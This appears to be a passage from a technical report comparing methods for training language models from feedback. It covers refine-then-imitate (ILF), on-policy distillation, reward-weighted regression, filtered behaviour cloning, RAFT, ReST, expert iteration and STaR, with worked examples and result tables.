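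|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5 | 28.4 | 50.3 | 66.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | – | 43.1 | 65.3 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 62.7 | 50.3 | 66.9 |
| SDPO | 73.0 | 68.8 | 49.6 | 68.3 |
| OPSD | – | – | 51.5 | 69.7 |
| DistIL | 76.1 | 71.9 | 55.3 | 71.1 |

AIME is a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. GRPO learned nothing from the hard problems, because when every attempt fails there is no difference in reward to learn from. For the science questions, the table shows the better of two GRPO variants. DistIL led on average, but not in every comparison. On materials science, for example, GRPO beat it with Qwen and SDPO beat it with Olmo. On coding problems, DistIL solved 48.2% of tasks, against 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO.

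Supervised fine-tuning, the step that ILF uses, lowered both models' accuracy on this exam. The training data were probably the reference solutions, which are less like the models' own writing than refinements would be. The result is therefore better evidence about the risk of imitating outside text than about ILF.

These results are weaker evidence for forward KL than they appear. In the mathematics experiments, a forward-KL version of OPSD matched or beat SDPO on all five benchmarks with the smaller model, but results with the larger model were mixed, and most differences were small. When Agrawal and colleagues removed DistIL's term that assigns blame for later mismatches, it did worse throughout training on materials science. But the proof of steady improvement assumes fixed prefixes, which leaves that term out, so the proof covers the version that did worse.

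### The case for reverse KL and the student's own text

Reverse KL suits a student that is much smaller than its teacher, as the variable-name example suggests. Liu, Wei and Zimmert also argue this, but they treat the direction of the divergence as a separate choice from whose text the student learns from. They prove that a student can reach the best possible accuracy in reverse KL by learning only from the teacher's text. If the student has access only to the teacher's probability for each token that appears, learning from its own text can take substantially more data, because that text may never include the answers to which the teacher gives high probability.

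Liu and colleagues also show that common training objectives for student-written text can fail. In their construction, a bad student often reaches a situation that a nearly perfect student would almost never enter but would handle badly. Judging both on the bad student's text therefore makes the better one look worse. They address this by giving less weight to situations that the student being evaluated would rarely reach.

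Training on the student's own text can work very well in practice. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) used reverse KL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter student to match a separate teacher, a copy of the same starting model improved through reinforcement learning. The student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%.

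The same method failed badly with another pair of models. The student's accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 5.4%, while 99.4% of its answers hit the length limit and 38% contained severe repetition. The teacher almost never generated such text, but it gave high scores to long, repetitive answers from the student. Excluding answers that hit the length limit raised average accuracy by about three points, and supervised fine-tuning before distillation also helped.

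Even in the successful runs, distillation made correct answers easier to produce, but Cui and colleagues found no problem that the trained student could solve and the original, given enough attempts, could not. After up to 1,024 attempts per problem and a manual check, the original had solved 73 problems, and the students trained by two teachers had solved 65 and 63 of these. For the four-output example, this suggests that learning from the student's own text would raise the probability of D slowly, whereas ILF's refinements put D directly into the training data.

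Long answers also make the teacher less useful. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter teacher continued partial answers written by a 1.5-billion-parameter student. As the student's part grew longer, the teacher reached the right answer less often and was less confident about the next token. The student learns little from an unsure teacher and drifts further. Adding a reward for tokens that keep the teacher confident raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score across six benchmarks by 2.6 points. Training on the teacher's text avoids this problem but brings back the mismatch between training and use. Neither problem is likely to be severe for a 48-token summary, but both are likely to be severe for answers of tens of thousands of tokens.

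### What fine-tuning achieved on summaries

The summarisation study tests the fitting step directly, because it fine-tuned the same GPT-3 model on three different datasets. For the same 5,000 Reddit posts, Scheurer and colleagues used refinements, human-written summaries, and the first drafts before any refinement. Evaluators then ranked the resulting summaries of 698 test posts. The table shows how often each method's summary beat a human-written one:

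| Source of the summaries | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on first drafts | 27.3% | – |
| text-davinci-001, no fine-tuning | 22.5% | – |
| ILF student, best of 64 | – | 50.8% |

Each figure has a standard error of 1.6 to 1.9 points. The row for text-davinci-001, which wrote the drafts, does not show the GPT-3 student's performance before training.

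The ILF student clearly beat text-davinci-001. It led the student trained on first drafts by 4 points, or about 1.7 standard errors. Its small lead over the student trained on human summaries is within the noise. The second evaluation used the same test summaries for these two methods, but their win rates rose by 4.7 and 6.5 points. Scheurer and colleagues attribute such shifts to noise in human judgements and to a different set of competing summaries.

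Fine-tuning on first drafts is a useful control because it involves no critique or selection. A student trained this way beat text-davinci-001, which wrote the drafts, by 4.8 points, though a perfect copy would only have matched it. The difference could be noise, or fine-tuning could have made the model more consistent. Either way, slightly more than half of ILF's lead over text-davinci-001 appeared without any refinement. ILF also needs a fair amount of data. With only 100 refinements, its student tied with the one trained on 100 first drafts and did worse than text-davinci-001.

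A student that imitated human summaries perfectly would beat them half the time. The student trained on human-written summaries did so only 28.9% of the time, or 35.4% in the second evaluation. The fitting step therefore fell well short of its target, because of limited data, limited capacity or compounding errors.

Scheurer and colleagues suggest that ILF did as well as it did because refinements are easier to imitate than human writing. They measured how surprising each dataset was to GPT-3 before fine-tuning, as the average negative log-likelihood, probably per token. They also measured the KL divergence between each fine-tuned model and the original in both directions:

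| Fine-tuning data | Negative log-likelihood under GPT-3 | KL(fine-tuned, GPT-3) | KL(GPT-3, fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Refinements | 1.37 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Human summaries | 1.61 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

GPT-3 assigns higher probability to refinements than to human summaries, as the explanation requires. The student trained on refinements also had a much lower loss on new refinements than the student trained on human summaries had on new human summaries. But this loss is the KL divergence between the data and the student plus the entropy of the data, which measures how varied the data is and which no student can reduce. The refinements all came from one model, while the human summaries came from 31 annotators, so the refinements are probably less varied. The loss on refinements would then be lower even if both students fitted their data equally well.

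Ease of imitation cannot be the whole explanation either, because first drafts were the easiest to imitate and the student trained on them did worst of the three. Ease and quality together fit the results better, since refinements are better than drafts and easier to imitate than human summaries. But three noisy win rates are too few to test an explanation with two factors.

The divergences surprised the team, who had expected training on refinements to change the model less than training on human summaries, because the refinements were closer to what the model already wrote. The team suggests that the larger change may partly explain ILF's better results. The results for the first drafts do not fit this explanation, since training on them changed the model more than training on human summaries did and gave a lower win rate.

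In the four-output example, likelier data can move a model further. Suppose every training example were A, which the base model already gives 60% of the time. The data would have an average negative log-likelihood of 0.51 nats under the base model, and a student that fitted it would end up 0.51 nats from the base model. Data that matched the base model's own mix of answers would have a higher negative log-likelihood, 0.93 nats, but fitting it would change nothing. Narrow data can be likely and still force a large change because the student has to stop giving the other answers. Refinements from a single model may be narrow in this way.

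The team also measured these divergences on 64-token texts that the models generated from an empty prompt. The figures therefore describe how far fine-tuning changed the models' general writing, not how far each student's summaries moved from GPT-3's or how close they came to the refinements.

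## Reward-weighted regression and filtered behaviour cloning

ILF gets better training examples from a refiner that sees a critique. An older family of methods trains the student on its own samples and changes only how much each one counts. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the approach these methods share, which is to weight each sample by some function of its reward and then fit the model to the weighted samples by supervised learning. ILF selects and fits examples in the same way, so comparing it with these methods isolates what the critique adds.

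### Reward-weighted regression

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, developed the method for robot arms, starting from a 1997 framework by Dayan and Hinton. They considered only problems in which each action earns its reward at once, as *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) points out. That restriction suits a language model that gets one score for a complete answer. In the notation used here, one round has three steps:

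1. Draw outputs from the current student.
2. Give each output x the weight exp(βR(x)).
3. Fine-tune the student on all the outputs, multiplying each one's loss by its weight.

The justification is an expectation-maximisation argument, which alternates between finding a lower bound on some quantity and raising that bound. The quantity here is the average of exp(βR) over the student's outputs. For any distribution q, Jensen's inequality gives

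log Σₓ πθ(x) exp(βR(x)) ≥ Σₓ q(x) log [ πθ(x) exp(βR(x)) / q(x) ]

The two sides are equal when q is proportional to πθ(x) exp(βR(x)), so the method first sets q to the current student tilted by the reward. It then holds q fixed and adjusts the student by supervised learning on samples from q, which minimises the forward KL divergence from q. Sampling from the current student with weights exp(βR) does the same job. Because the bound equalled the true value before the adjustment and the adjustment raises the bound, the average of exp(βR) cannot fall. A student flexible enough to match q becomes

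π_new(x | c) = π_old(x | c) exp(βR(x | c)) / Z

Scheurer and colleagues used the same kind of bound in ILF's appendix, but their q runs through drafts, critiques and revisions.

In the four-output example, a hundred draws from the base model contain on average 60 As with weight 1, 30 Bs with weight 2.72, and nine Cs and one D with weight 7.39. After normalising, the student gives A 0.28, B 0.38, C 0.31 and D 0.03, which is exactly the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. Reward-weighted regression doesn't need ILF's assumption that q is constant, because its samples come from the prior, so π0 cancels out of the importance weight and leaves exp(βR)/Z. π0 doesn't cancel when a refiner generates the samples.

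Peters and Schaal use the weight τ exp(−τr), where r must be a cost for the method to work. Setting R = −r and β = τ recovers the form above, and normalising removes the factor τ. They re-estimate τ in every round as one divided by the weighted average cost, so β grows as the robot's errors shrink. On a one-dimensional problem, learning was about four times faster with this re-estimation than with a fixed τ. ILF takes the limit of infinite β, so its weights don't sharpen gradually.

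### Why a baseline matters

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) subtracts a baseline V from the reward before taking the exponential, so the weight becomes exp(β(R − V)). (The paper uses β for the temperature, which is 1/β in this report.) V is the average reward the model can expect in a given situation, which for a language model is the prompt, and R − V is the advantage.

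For a single prompt the baseline changes nothing, because exp(−βV) is the same for every output and cancels. It matters when a developer pools weighted samples from many prompts. The forward KL divergence to the tilted target calls for weights exp(βR)/Z(c), and the usual regression formula leaves out Z(c). Prompts with high average reward then dominate the loss. Take an easy prompt that the model gets right 90% of the time and a hard one that it gets right 10% of the time, with reward 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The table gives the average weight of a sample from each prompt:

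| Weight | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2, no baseline | 6.75 | 1.64 |
| β = 2, with baseline | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| β = 10, no baseline | 19,824 | 2,204 |
| β = 10, with baseline | 2.4 | 811 |

Without a baseline, the student trains mostly on prompts it can already do. The baseline nearly corrects this when β is small, because log Z(c) is then close to βV(c). When β is large it overcorrects, and the hard prompt gets over three hundred times the weight of the easy one. Peng and colleagues cap the weights to keep very large ones from destabilising training. ILF makes the exact correction by normalising the weights for each prompt to sum to one.

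On five simulated locomotion tasks, reward-weighted regression reached final scores between 181 and 1,400, while Peng and colleagues' method reached scores between 3,405 and 9,136. The baseline accounts for only part of this gap, because their method also trains on stored samples from earlier rounds, and removing either the baseline or the stored samples hurt performance noticeably.

Training on stored samples brings advantage-weighted regression closer to ILF. The student is a tilted version of the mixture of policies that produced the samples. If a refiner produced them, the student would fit q(x) exp(βR(x)), as ILF's student does. Peng and colleagues tested a similar case by training on fixed recordings of another policy, and the student did about as well as that policy or better.

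Even with a baseline, every weight is positive, so training directly raises the probability of bad answers too. Song and colleagues' method instead gives failures a negative weight.

### Keeping only the successes

Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning of a policy from recorded examples. Filtered behaviour cloning first discards every example whose reward is below a threshold, so the weights are 1 and 0. If a share w of the base model's outputs pass, the student fits

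π(x | c) = π0(x | c) / w for outputs that pass, and 0 for the rest

This is the definition of a conditional probability. The student learns what the base model would write, given that it succeeds. Every passing output becomes 1/w times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the base model is

KL(π, π0) = Σₓ π(x | c) log(1/w) = −log w

Of all distributions that always succeed, π is the closest to the base model π0 in KL divergence. For any such distribution p, KL(p, π0) = −log w + KL(p, π), where w is the base model's probability of success. KL(p, π) is never negative, and it is zero only when p = π.

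In the example, a threshold of 1 keeps C and D. The same filter gives two different students, depending on who wrote the samples:

| Source of samples | Share that passes | C (plain) | D (odd) | KL from the source | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Refiner | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 3.38 |

Both students earn the full reward every time, but the one that learns from refinements ends up further from the base model.

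*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that when the samples come from the model itself, the filtered policy gives the largest first-order gain in success rate within a χ² divergence limit that the data determine. This divergence from the old policy is the squared relative change in probability, averaged over choices sampled from the old policy. For a single choice, such as a whole answer to one prompt, the relative gain in success rate exactly equals the χ² divergence.

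In the example, filtering the base model's samples raises the success rate from 0.10 to 1, a relative gain of 9, and the χ² divergence is also 9. Filtering the refiner's samples gives the same gain, but the χ² divergence from the base model is about 51. Most of that change comes from D and adds nothing to the reward. Russo suggests using the size of the policy change as a diagnostic of improvement, since it needs no new samples or labels. For ILF, this diagnostic would overstate the improvement.

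Graded rewards fit the same theory if we treat R as the probability of success, so that B succeeds half the time. The weights are then R, and the student gives B a probability of 0.60, C 0.36 and D 0.04. Brun and Sun (2026) note in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that reward-weighted regression has the same update when its weights are the rewards themselves instead of their exponentials.

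Filtering on success changes the policy cautiously, and sometimes hardly at all. Russo describes two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, which the old policy chooses equally often. After filtering, the policy chooses the better action 50.5% of the time, which closes 1% of the gap to always choosing it. He also shows that the first gradient step of fine-tuning on the successes points in the same direction as REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. A developer who draws fresh samples after every step is therefore doing reinforcement learning, while one who takes many steps on the same samples is imitating a fixed target. Neither description fits ILF's critique-driven samples, because the student did not write them.

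### Prompts without successes

Like reward weighting, filtering can use only sampled answers, so an output that starts at probability zero stays at zero however many rounds of training follow. Brun and Sun prove that repeated filtering converges to the best policy among the choices that the starting policy sometimes makes. They exclude situations in which the starting policy never earns any reward, because the update is undefined there.

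The problem grows with the length of the task. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) constructs a task with H steps and no randomness in its outcomes, in which learning the better first action from whole recordings takes on the order of 10^(H/2) recordings, or ten billion for 20 steps. Methods that estimate the value of individual steps need far fewer, because they can learn from the good parts of failed attempts. Similarly, a filter on whole answers throws away a program with nine right lines and one wrong one, whereas a refiner can keep the nine right lines if a critique identifies the wrong one.

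Prompts with low success rates also tend to disappear from the training set. Suppose a developer makes five attempts at each of three prompts, with success rates of 90%, 10% and 1%. The chance of at least one success is nearly 100% for the first prompt, 41% for the second and 5% for the third. If the developer trains on every success, the easiest prompt supplies 89% of the examples on average and the hardest 1%. Keeping at most one success per prompt evens out the shares among the remaining prompts but does not restore those with no successes. In the four-output example, five attempts by the base model contain no fully right answer 59% of the time, compared with 0.2% for five independent refinements.

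### Luck

Some successes are due more to luck than to the action that preceded them. The clearest examples come from return-conditioned learning, which trains a model on all recordings with the total reward, or return, as an extra input, then sets that input to a high value when the model is used. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that the resulting policy is the one that produced the recordings, with each action's probability multiplied by the factor by which that action changes the chance of the requested return. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the same identity for continuous returns. Filtering for one particular return gives the same policy.

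Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a problem with three actions, which the recorded policy chooses equally often. One always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large. If a developer keeps only the episodes that earned 1, two thirds of them contain the safe action and one third the gamble. A student that imitates these episodes averages −0.17, although the safe action would always have earned 1. Collecting more data would not change this, because the filter removes every episode in which the gamble lost.

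Two further cases from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, here with 10% as the small probability, separate harmful filters from weak ones. In both, the filter keeps episodes that paid 1:

| Choices and how often the recorded policy makes them | Average before | Average after filtering | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 0.9 (half the time) or a 10% chance of 1 (half the time) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
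| A 90% chance of 1 (10% of the time) or a 10% chance of 1 (90% of the time) | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the filter removes the better action entirely because 0.9 never reaches the threshold. In the second row, the filter improves the policy but leaves it well short of the best one. Russo's theorem explains the difference, since it shows that conditioning on the outcome the developer wants to maximise cannot lower that outcome's average. In the second row that outcome is a payment of 1, but in the first row the developer wants a high average payment and the filter keeps only payments of 1. In a simulation with 100 actions, Russo finds that moderately high thresholds work better than treating the reward as a probability of success, while very high thresholds select volatile actions and make the policy worse than it was.

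Exponential weights have the same fault in a milder form. Suppose one answer always scores 0.6, and another scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. At β = 2, the first has a weight of 3.32 and the second has an average weight of 4.19, so reward-weighted regression gives more weight to the answer with the lower average score. Weighting by the reward itself gives more weight to the first answer.

Text generation involves no luck of this sort, because each token the model chooses is added to the text, but luck can still enter through the judge. Suppose the judge in the four-output example passes every fully right answer and also passes A or B at random one time in ten. Then 47% of the base model's passing samples are not fully right, compared with 4% of the refiner's. The base model's figure is high because its wrong answers are so much more common than its right ones. Critiques therefore protect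 against a noisy judge as well as supplying rare answers. The benefit is greatest on hard prompts, since every passing sample is wrong when the model never gets the prompt right.

Judging each answer twice and requiring two passes would cut the 47% to 8% if the two errors are independent. In a related remedy, Paster and colleagues group recorded episodes so that the grouping carries no information about the environment's random outcomes, then condition on each group's average return. In a version of the puzzle game 2048 where the best possible score was 1, this raised the score from 0.57 to 0.81. Neither remedy helps against a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

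### RAFT and ReST

Two language-model methods from 2023 use these ideas without a critique, and they treat hard prompts differently. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) draws K answers to each prompt from the current model, fine-tunes on the answer that a reward model ranks highest for each prompt, and repeats. Every prompt supplies one training example per round, even if all its answers are poor. In the four-output example, one round with K = 5 would move the base model to probabilities of 0.08 for A, 0.51 for B, 0.37 for C and 0.04 for D.

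In 59% of cases, then, the student trains on an answer that is only partly right, which is still an improvement for a model that answers A 60% of the time. A filter with a threshold of 1 would drop the prompt in those cases, and the model would learn nothing from it.

Dong and colleagues state an optimum that gives all the probability to the single highest-reward answer, as ILF's target does at infinite β. They also offer an optional penalty, which lowers an answer's reward when the current model gives that answer a higher probability than the original model did. In the first round the two models are identical, so the penalty is zero for every answer.

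The RAFT paper tests the method on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and reports gains in reward and in other automatic measures. A smaller reward model, which agreed with people's choices in 75% of held-out comparisons, ranked the answers. RAFT also needs less memory than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm at the time. PPO usually keeps four models in memory at once, whereas RAFT can load one at a time because sampling, scoring and fine-tuning are separate stages.

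Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 and tested on machine translation, filters outputs by a reward threshold. The model generates a large batch of outputs, and the developers fine-tune it on those with rewards above the threshold. They then raise the threshold and fine-tune again on the same batch before generating a new one. Reusing a batch reduces sampling but limits what the model can learn. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would first give B 0.75, C 0.23 and D 0.03, and a threshold of 1 would then give C 0.90 and D 0.10.

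Developers still use this kind of training alongside reinforcement learning. Russo describes fine-tuning on high-reward samples as a core part of post-training pipelines, citing the reports on Meta's Llama models. He also says that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used it to stabilise reinforcement learning. His own results concern exact filtering with unlimited data, so they do not predict the size of the gains for a network trained on a finite sample.

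### A filter that learns from verbal judgements

*Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (Zhong, Misra and colleagues, 2024) uses language to decide which actions to keep. Its three benchmarks, in which an agent follows written instructions, are ALFWorld (a text version of a simulated kitchen), ScienceWorld (a text simulation of basic experiments) and Touchdown (navigation in Google Street View).

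"Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models" first cloned a policy from demonstrations and recorded its actions. For each 20-step segment, GPT-4 judged whether the agent was on the right track and listed the steps that had helped. A 770-million-parameter Language Feedback Model learned to reproduce these judgements one step at a time. It then judged further actions by the policy, and the policy trained on the approved actions together with the demonstrations.

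As a comparison, they had GPT-4 choose actions for the policy to imitate, with the same budget of 100,000 output tokens. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each policy completed in the test environments. Only the policy in the last row had trained in those environments.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Plus actions chosen by GPT-4 | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
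| Plus own actions that the feedback model approved | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| Plus one round of the same in the test environments | 74.6 | 49.3 | 62.8 |

The policy got worse on two of the three benchmarks when it imitated GPT-4's actions, but improved slightly on all three when it imitated its own approved actions. Zhong and colleagues argue that judging an action is easier than choosing one, especially where many actions are possible. Most of the gain appears in the last row, where the feedback model judged the policy's actions in the test environments. This step needed no new demonstrations or calls to GPT-4, but the policy practised in the same environments where the team then tested it.

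The filter's agreement with GPT-4, measured by an F1 score out of 100, was 93 on ALFWorld, 84 on ScienceWorld and 44 on Touchdown. The policy still improved on Touchdown, but the comparison does not include a policy that imitated its own actions without a filter, so it does not show how much of that gain came from the filter's judgements.

Filtering by step wastes less data than filtering whole answers, because helpful steps from a failed attempt can stay in the training set. But each judgement can only approve or reject what the policy did. Zhong and colleagues also trained a feedback model to explain its verdicts, and it agreed with GPT-4 almost as often as the model that gave only verdicts. People can read the explanations to check the training data, but the policy still imitates only the approved actions. In ILF, the explanation goes to a refiner, which can use it to write something the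 student would not have tried.

These methods all fit the student by forward KL, but to different distributions. The last column of the table shows the probabilities of C and D after one round from the base model, with β = 2 for exponential weights, five samples for ranking, and a final threshold of 1 for filters. The entry for Language Feedback Models is calculated assuming a filter that approves only fully correct answers.

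| Method | Who writes the samples | Weight on each sample | Distribution fitted by forward KL | C, D in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | Current student | exp(βR) | Student tilted by reward | 0.31, 0.03 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Current and earlier students | exp(β(R − V)), capped | Mixture of students tilted by reward | 0.31, 0.03 |
| Filtered behaviour cloning | Fixed source, here the base model | 1 above the threshold, otherwise 0 | Source, given success | 0.90, 0.10 |
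| RAFT | Current student | 1 for the best of K, otherwise 0 | Student's best-of-K answers | 0.37, 0.04 |
| ReST | Current student | 1 above a rising threshold, otherwise 0 | Student, given success | 0.90, 0.10 |
| Language Feedback Models | Current student, one action at a time | 1 if the feedback model approves, otherwise 0 | Student's approved actions | 0.90, 0.10 |
| ILF (refine-then-imitate) | Refiner, with a critique in view | 1 for the best of N, otherwise 0 | Refiner's best-of-N revisions | 0.29, 0.71 |

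## Expert iteration and self-taught reasoning

Reward weighting and filtering can only choose among answers that the student already produces. Other methods improve the answers and then train the student to imitate the improved versions, as ILF does using critiques. Expert iteration improves answers by searching ahead, and self-taught reasoning by showing the student the correct answer.

### Imitating a search

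Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed expert iteration for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain of stones. A neural network, the apprentice, picks a move at a glance. A slower tree search, the expert, simulates thousands of continuations before it picks one. Each round has four steps:

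1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the researchers take one position from each game.
2. At each position, the expert simulates 10,000 games and counts how often it tried each move.
3. The apprentice trains to predict these counts, as proportions, from the position alone.
4. The new apprentice guides the search in the next round, which makes the expert stronger.

The guidance in step 4 is a bonus in the score that decides which move to simulate next. Leaving out a device that speeds up early estimates, the score of move m in position s is

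r(s, m)/n(s, m) + k √( log n(s) / n(s, m) ) + 100 × π(m | s) / ( n(s, m) + 1 )

Here n is the number of simulations, r is the sum of their results and k is a constant. The first term is the move's average result so far, the second is larger for moves the search has seldom tried, and the third is based on the probability the apprentice gives the move. If that probability is 0.5, the third term starts at 50 and falls to 0.5 after 99 tries, so the simulated results gradually come to matter more than the apprentice's prediction.

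The apprentice's loss is −Σₘ [ n(s, m)/n(s) ] log π(m | s), so training is a forward-KL fit to the expert's distribution, like ILF's fit to the refinements. Anthony and colleagues also tried training only on the move that the search tried most often, which corresponds to using ILF's single best refinement. Both apprentices mispredicted the expert's choice about 47% of the time, but the one trained on the proportions n(s, m)/n(s) was 50 Elo points stronger, an expected score of about 57% against the other. The proportions show when two moves are nearly as good as each other, so the apprentice can give up accuracy there to be more accurate in positions where the choice matters. This is some evidence for keeping several weighted revisions in ILF, if the judge's scores are as informative as the search's counts.

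After training on 400,000 positions on a 9×9 board, the apprentice played about as well as the plain search it had imitated, winning 87 of 162 games. Search guided by the apprentice won 97% of its games against the plain search, whereas doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. Starting from the same network, expert iteration learned stronger policies than REINFORCE, and learned them faster. Later apprentices, playing without search, were stronger than earlier search-based experts.

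The final expert won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when each side ran 10,000 simulations per move. It still won 55.6% when MoHex had more than six times as much search time. Anthony and colleagues could not test it against newer versions of MoHex, which were stronger.

DeepMind developed the same loop independently for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, and used roughly 100,000 times as much computation in training.

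### Critique in place of search

ILF has the same structure as expert iteration. The student is the apprentice, the prompt is the position, and drafting, criticising, revising and selecting replace the search. The two methods differ mainly in where the improvement comes from.

| | Expert iteration | ILF |
|---|---|---|
| Source of improvement | Simulating a game with known rules | Information from a critic |
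| What the teacher sees and the student does not | Nothing | The draft and the critique |
| Check on the result | The game's exact outcome | A judge or unit tests |
| What makes the teacher better next round | The improved apprentice guides the search | A better refiner or better critiques |

The search does more computation than the apprentice but has no extra information, because the position and the rules determine everything else. A large enough network could therefore, in principle, learn to choose the same moves without searching. A critique, however, may add facts that the prompt does not contain.

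In the coding example, the critique included an instruction to ignore negative numbers and zero, but the task description already specified positive numbers, so the student can learn to follow that requirement without seeing the critique. The student can also learn a preference common to all the critiques, such as one for fuller summaries. It cannot learn to meet a demand that varies from case to case and appears only in the critique.

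A student in that position learns an average, which can favour a bland answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) formalises this problem to explain why models repeat themselves. Suppose there are ten equally common situations, each with its own correct response. In every situation, the training data contain the correct response 90% of the time and the same easy response the other 10%. A learner that cannot tell the situations apart gives each correct response a probability of 0.09 and the easy one 0.10, so the easy response becomes the most likely.

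### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, cite expert iteration as an inspiration. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, trains a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It needs questions with known final answers, plus about ten examples of worked reasoning. Each round goes as follows:

1. The model reads a question, preceded by the worked examples, and writes reasoning and an answer.
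2. If the answer is right, the question and the reasoning go into the training set.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer in its prompt. If it now reaches that answer, the new reasoning goes into the training set without the hint.
4. The developers fine-tune the original model on this set and use the result to start the next round.

Without step 3, each round is filtered behaviour cloning on the model's own samples. Zelikman and colleagues found that this loop stops improving once the model solves no new problems, since it learns nothing from its failures. They call step 3 rationalisation. For example, when a multiple-choice question asks where to put grapes just before checking out, the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the model explains that grocery items go there before checkout. The training example keeps the reasoning but removes the mark,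 "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".

They tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. CommonsenseQA consists of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K of grade-school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
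| Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5 | 10.7 |

A GPT-3 model thirty times the size of the one used in STaR, fine-tuned to answer CommonsenseQA directly, reached 73.0%. Rationalisation raised the share of CommonsenseQA training questions that STaR could use from 69.7% to 86.7%. On GSM8K, rationalisation supplied only 0.5% of the questions, and that run also had ten extra rounds, so the 0.6-point gain is weak evidence about the effect of rationalisation. These accuracies are now only of historical interest, since later models do far better on both tests.

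Rationalisation had its clearest effect on adding two numbers. After one round, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. Rationalisation also let the model learn several number lengths at once, whereas without it the model had to master each length before making progress on the next.

### What the hidden text reveals

Rationalisation, like ILF, deletes the extra text from the prompt before fine-tuning. But STaR's hint contains the answer that its filter checks, so the model can pass by copying it, however poor the reasoning. In ILF's code study, the critique describes a bug, but the revision still has to pass unit tests. The summarisation study is closer to STaR, because its judge checks whether the revision follows the critique, which the refiner has just read.

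Suppose that the model's reasoning is sound 40% of the time, that sound reasoning always reaches the right answer, and that unsound reasoning reaches it only by luck or copying:

| Setting | Unsound reasoning that passes | Unsound share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended answer, no lucky guesses | 0% | 0% |
| Five options | 20% | 23% |
| Two options | 50% | 43% |
| Correct answer in view | 100% | 60% |

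The last row is a worst case, because seeing the answer may also help the model find sound reasoning, as Zelikman and colleagues hoped. They acknowledge that questions with few options yield many poor rationales, and they leave filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem. They also tried sampling more randomly instead of rationalising, but this produced more right answers from wrong reasoning, and training on those samples gave worse models.

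Zelikman and colleagues suggest that rationalisation could be a form of importance sampling, with the hinted model as the proposal. They describe rationalisation as sampling from p(z | c, a), the probability of reasoning z given question c and answer a. Filtered behaviour cloning samples from exactly this distribution, because it generates reasoning without a hint and keeps only the successes. A model that sees the answer in its prompt samples from a different distribution.

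The four-output example shows the gap if C is reasoning that derives the answer and D is reasoning that only states it. The base model's successes are 90% C and 10% D, which is the correct posterior. If the refiner column describes the hinted model, that model's successes are 29% C and 71% D. STaR applies no importance weights, so a student trained only on rationalised examples would mostly learn to state answers without deriving them.

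### Which gradient STaR follows

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, start from the same probability model and ask what training should maximise. They treat the reasoning as a hidden variable, so the chance of a right answer is a sum over all reasoning that reaches it:

p(a | c) = Σ π(z | c), over all z that reach a

Their method, TRICE, maximises the average of log p(a | c) over the training questions. The gradient is

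∇ log p(a | c) = Σ_z p(z | c, a) ∇ log π(z | c)

Following this gradient means sampling reasoning from the posterior and fine-tuning on it. The same expectation-maximisation argument justifies reward-weighted regression. Unlike ILF's stated target, this posterior has a proper prior, the model itself.

Zelikman and colleagues derived STaR as an approximation to the gradient of the success rate p(a | c), without the logarithm. The two gradients are related by

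∇ p(a | c) = p(a | c) × ∇ log p(a | c)

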